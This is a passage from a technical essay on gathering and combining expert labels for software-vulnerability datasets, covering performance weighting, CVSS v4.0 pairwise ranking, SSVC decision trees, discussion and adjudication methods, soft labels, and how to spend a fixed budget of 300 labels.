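Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were real. They shuffled the answers among the members of each panel a thousand times, so that good and bad answers fell to each expert by chance. If the differences were only noise, the real panel's average accuracy should exceed that of 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. Weighting by performance can work only where such lasting differences exist, so there is reason to expect less from it for CVSS scores. In Wunder and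 colleagues' survey, CVSS raters agreed with their own earlier answers only slightly more often than with another rater's.

None of the 49 studies concerned software security, but Sommestad, Holm and Ekstedt (2012) applied the method to it in *Estimates of success rates of remote arbitrary code execution attacks*. They had experts judge 24 scenarios in which an attacker tries to run code on somebody else's machine. The weighted estimates of success ranged from 15% to 67% for attacks on servers and from 43% to 67% for attacks on clients, such as a user's own computer. In another study, Sommestad and colleagues asked how long a penetration tester would need to find an unknown flaw. The weighted estimate gave the tester an even chance of finding a high-severity flaw in two weeks, whatever security measures the developers had taken.

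These estimates weren't compared with real outcomes, so we can't tell whether equal weights would have done worse. In *Success Rate of Remote Code Execution Attacks*, Holm, Sommestad and colleagues asked fifteen experts who took part in a cyber defence exercise how three factors affect an attack's chance of success, including whether the target prevents data in memory from running as code. The experts were fairly inaccurate when checked against real attacks, though a model that weighted them by expertise was probably better. This mildly supports unequal weights but doesn't clearly test Cooke's method, because expertise can mean something other than a score on seed questions. The evidence for performance weights in security therefore comes mostly from other fields.

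Labels such as "secure" have no ranges to score, but raters' votes can still be weighted by accuracy. If raters err independently and are as likely to mislabel secure code as insecure code, the best weight for a rater with accuracy a is ln(a / (1 − a)). A rater who is 90% accurate gets a weight of 2.20 and one who is 70% accurate gets 0.85, so the better rater should outvote two of the weaker ones. A simple majority of these three would be right 86.8% of the time, less often than the best rater alone.

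Identifying the best rater is difficult. With ten test questions, the weaker rater would score at least as well as the better one about 19% of the time. The questions also need trustworthy answers, and execution oracles are the obvious source. But flaws that an exploit can demonstrate are not typical of all flaws, and a rater who excels at finding memory errors may be poor at spotting a missing permission check.

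### Pairwise comparison

Another approach is to ask experts which of two flaws is worse, instead of asking them to score each one. A strict rater might give two flaws 8 and 7 out of 10 while a lenient one gives them 6 and 5, but both agree about which is worse. Asking only for comparisons removes this consistent difference in strictness without anyone having to measure it.

FIRST used comparisons to build the scores of CVSS version 4.0. Its specification describes the process:

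1. FIRST sorted about 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 groups.
2. Experts compared combinations that represented the groups and judged which was more severe.
3. FIRST calculated an order of the groups from these comparisons, from least to most severe.
4. Experts chose the points in this order where one severity band ends and the next begins, so that the bands stayed compatible with version 3.
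5. FIRST spread the groups in each band over the scores available there, such as 9.0 to 10.0 for critical.
6. A small adjustment within each group makes the score respond to every change of answer. FIRST intended this adjustment to be no larger than the uncertainty in the experts' ranking.

The 270 groups form 36,315 possible pairs, and comparisons alone can't determine where "high" begins. Step 4 therefore requires the absolute judgement that the comparisons had avoided, though FIRST needs to make it only once for everybody.

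The procedure determines how severe a given set of answers is, but it doesn't address raters giving different answers, which caused most of the problems in version 3.1.

Comparisons don't always make raters more consistent. *Assessing Information Security Risks using Pairwise Weighting* asked people to rate the probability and severity of 105 possible incidents, such as a flaw in login tokens that lets an outsider into the local network. Some used a traditional questionnaire and others used one based on pairwise weighting. The pairwise questionnaire didn't make raters agree more, whether or not they were experts. Differences in how strict the raters were may not have been the main cause of disagreement. They may have imagined different networks when they read about the same incident, which comparisons can't correct.

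### Structured questions and discussion

For raters who understand a question differently, it makes more sense to break the question into parts with defined answers. SSVC, the decision tree for prioritising flaws, does this. The version from CISA asks about four things:

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| What evidence of exploitation exists? | None, public proof of concept, active |
| How much control or information does an attacker gain? | Partial, total |
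| Can an attacker automate the early steps of an attack? | No, yes |
| How much would it harm the organisation's mission and the public? | Low, medium, high |

The answers lead to one of four recommendations, from "Track" (patch on the normal schedule) to "Act" (patch as soon as possible). There is no score to calculate, so a rater can't easily adjust an answer to reach a preferred number, though a rater who knows the tree can still see which recommendation each branch leads to.

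CERT/CC's researchers tested SSVC's questions while designing it. Six of the system's authors independently rated nine vulnerabilities from the same sheet of evidence. Agreement varied widely between questions and was strongest on evidence of exploitation, which a rater can largely look up. The researchers then rewrote the descriptions, which was a sensible use of a small pilot. However, people who wrote the questions probably agree about them more than other analysts would.

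Raters need further rules even when the possible answers are defined. The team that rated 600 Microsoft flaws for Koscinski and colleagues decided, for instance, that an attack is not automatable if a user has to click on a malicious link, and that "remote code execution" in a description indicates total impact. Another team could reasonably choose different rules, so a dataset of SSVC ratings should include the rules its raters used.

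Structured threat descriptions may also help some raters and hinder others. In *A Test of Structured Threat Descriptions for Information Security*, they didn't reduce the differences between raters overall, but there were strong signs that they did among the raters with the most expertise. Non-experts seemed to do better with ordinary descriptions. The raters judged their own expertise, so the split between the groups is uncertain, but experts could plausibly use the extra detail while others are confused by it.

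Calibration examples are practice items that raters label before the real work begins. Raters then compare their labels with reference answers and discuss the differences. This should reduce differences in strictness and interpretation, as it may have done in the payment-protocol study by Aviv and colleagues. But raters also learn any mistakes in the reference answers, so a team that calibrates on one senior reviewer's labels will agree with that reviewer more often, even when the reviewer is wrong.

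Discussion after labelling can correct slips and supply missing facts. In the Delphi method, experts answer separately, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own answers over several rounds. In adjudication, another expert decides the cases where the others disagree. Many teams simply talk until they agree.

All of these can produce agreement without accuracy. Suppose again that three raters are each 78% accurate and make independent errors. They will agree from the start on 48.5% of functions. For the rest, the result depends on what happens in the discussion:

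| What happens when raters split | Final labels that are right | Final agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows the person who spoke first | 78.0% | 100% |
| The minority gives way | 87.6% | 100% |
| Anyone who is right persuades the others | 98.9% | 100% |

A good discussion is better than a vote because a lone dissenter who has found a real attack can show it to the others. If the discussion goes badly, the result is no better than a single rater's judgement and costs three times as much. The final labels look the same either way. The Delphi method keeps panellists anonymous, which makes it harder to defer to the most senior person, but they still see the majority view and may move towards it to avoid being the odd one out.

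Raters may change their answers during a discussion to correct a mistake ("I missed the call on line 40") or to concede ("I can live with insecure"). A developer can tell these cases apart only with a record of what each rater thought beforehand and why anyone changed their mind. Outliers deserve this attention because, as Martin Vegue warns in *Aggregating Expert Opinion*, an average hides the person with the extreme answer, who may have misread the question or may know something the others don't.

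Adjudication needs fewer labels than voting. Two raters with these error rates disagree on 34% of functions. If a third rater labels only those functions, without seeing the earlier labels, the final labels are as accurate as a three-way vote but take an average of 2.34 labels per function instead of three. An adjudicator who also sees the raters' written arguments could be more accurate, or could be swayed by the better-written one.

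### Keeping the disagreement

Sometimes the disagreement itself is worth keeping. A soft label records a probability instead of a verdict. If two out of three raters call a function insecure, the developer trains the model towards 67% instead of 100%. The usual loss for such a label, where q is the recorded probability and p is the model's prediction, is:

Loss = −[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

It is lowest when p equals q, so a model that fits the data reports doubt where the raters were divided.

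The share of raters who voted for a label is a crude estimate of the probability that the label is correct. If three independent raters are each 78% accurate, and there are as many secure functions as insecure ones, a two-to-one majority is right 78% of the time and a unanimous vote 97.8% of the time, whereas the vote shares are 67% and 100%. Probabilities from Dawid–Skene can correct this if the model's assumptions hold. Either way, readers can't tell from a soft label of 0.67 whether one rater made a mistake, the policy was unclear or everyone was guessing.

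Separate outputs preserve more. A developer can train one model to predict what each rater, or each role, would say about a piece of code. The simplest version for secure and insecure labels gives every function one risk score and every rater a personal threshold:

ln(P(rater j says insecure) / P(rater j says secure)) = risk score − threshold of rater j

If raters differ only in how risky a function must seem before they flag it, estimating each rater's threshold and adjusting for it removes strictness from the risk score. The developer can then choose a threshold instead of accepting the average of whichever raters were available. Estimating the thresholds requires raters to label some of the same functions, or at least requires functions to be assigned to raters at random.

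When raters answer different questions, the model needs a separate output for each question. For example, curl's maintainers called 36 findings bugs but not vulnerabilities. A model can learn both answers if it has one output for "real defect" and another for "vulnerability under this project's policy". With a single output, the two answers would be contradictory labels for the same finding.

Koscinski and colleagues did something similar for SSVC. The harm to an organisation's mission depends on the organisation, so they calculated three results for each flaw, one for each possible level of harm. Users could then choose the level that applied to them instead of relying on a rater's guess. The three sets of recommendations agreed only weakly with one another, so a single guess in the dataset would have determined many of the results.

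Letting raters abstain helps when they lack the facts. If the raters in the third row of the voting table could answer "can't tell", they would leave 44% of the functions unlabelled and label the rest correctly. Without that option, 78% of their labels are correct. Real raters won't always know what they are missing, and some may abstain to avoid hard work. Leaving out the functions they abstain on also makes a dataset easier than real code, so a benchmark should report abstentions. A code model might learn from them when to ask for another file.

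### How to spend 300 labels

A developer who can afford 300 expert labels could label 300 functions once each or 100 functions three times each. Suppose unlabelled functions are free and raters are 78% accurate, with independent errors. As with flipped preference pairs, random errors at rate ε multiply the signal in each label by 1 − 2ε, so n labels are worth about n(1 − 2ε)² error-free labels.

| Plan | Functions | Labels that are right | Number right | Worth in error-free labels |
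|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label each | 300 | 78.0% | 234 | 94 |
| Two labels, and a third to settle splits | 128 | 87.6% | 112 | 72 |
| Three labels each | 100 | 87.6% | 88 | 57 |

For training, labelling 300 functions once each is better than labelling 100 functions three times each and taking the majority vote, at every level of expert accuracy above 50%. If each expert is right with probability a, three independent votes multiply the signal per function by 1 + 2a(1 − a), which is never more than 1.5. A function's value for training grows with the square of this signal, so voting makes each function at most 2.25 times as valuable but requires three times as many labels.

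Single labels are also better for a benchmark that only has to rank two models. If the models are 90% and 86% accurate, like models A and B earlier, and make independent mistakes, the worse one would score higher about 18% of the time with 300 single labels and 22% with 100 triple ones. But label errors are a bigger problem if the score itself matters, because a perfect model would score only 78% on the single labels, compared with 88% on the triple ones.

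The result changes if each function takes a lot of work to prepare. A rater who needs the callers, the documentation and a running copy of the software can't start until somebody has set them up. Once this setup takes more than about one and a half times as much work as a single label, collecting three labels per function becomes the better plan.

The comparison also changes if the errors aren't independent. If every rater makes the same mistakes, 100 triple labels contain 78 right answers and 300 single labels contain 234, but a model wouldn't learn to avoid the shared mistakes from either set. If the errors come from missing files, as in the third row of the voting table, the money would be better spent on fetching those files. Assuming that fetching the right file costs as much as one label, the developer could buy 150 labels with full context, all of them right, which is worth more than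 any of the plans above.

With single labels, the developer can't tell which of these situations applies. A mixed plan would have the same three raters independently label 40 randomly chosen functions, then use the other 180 labels on one function each, assigned to the raters at random. This covers 220 functions and is worth about 79 error-free labels, 15 fewer than using only single labels, but it lets the developer compare the raters. Each pair should disagree on about 14 of the 40 shared functions. If the same rater gives the stricter label in 12 of those 14, the two probably differ in strictness, and the developer can adjust for it in all 220 labels. If most of the disagreements disappear once the raters see the calling code, the developer should show them that code for the next 300 labels.
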